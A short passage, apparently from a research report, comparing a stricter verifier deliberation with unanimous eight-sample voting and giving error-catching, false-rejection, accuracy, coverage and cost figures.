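The verifier still caught errors that the vote missed. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the stricter deliberation withheld approval on eight of them, but it also withheld approval on 27 questions where the unanimous vote was right. Answers that both methods marked as reliable were correct 96.3% of the time, but they covered only 54% of the questions and took about 14 calls each.
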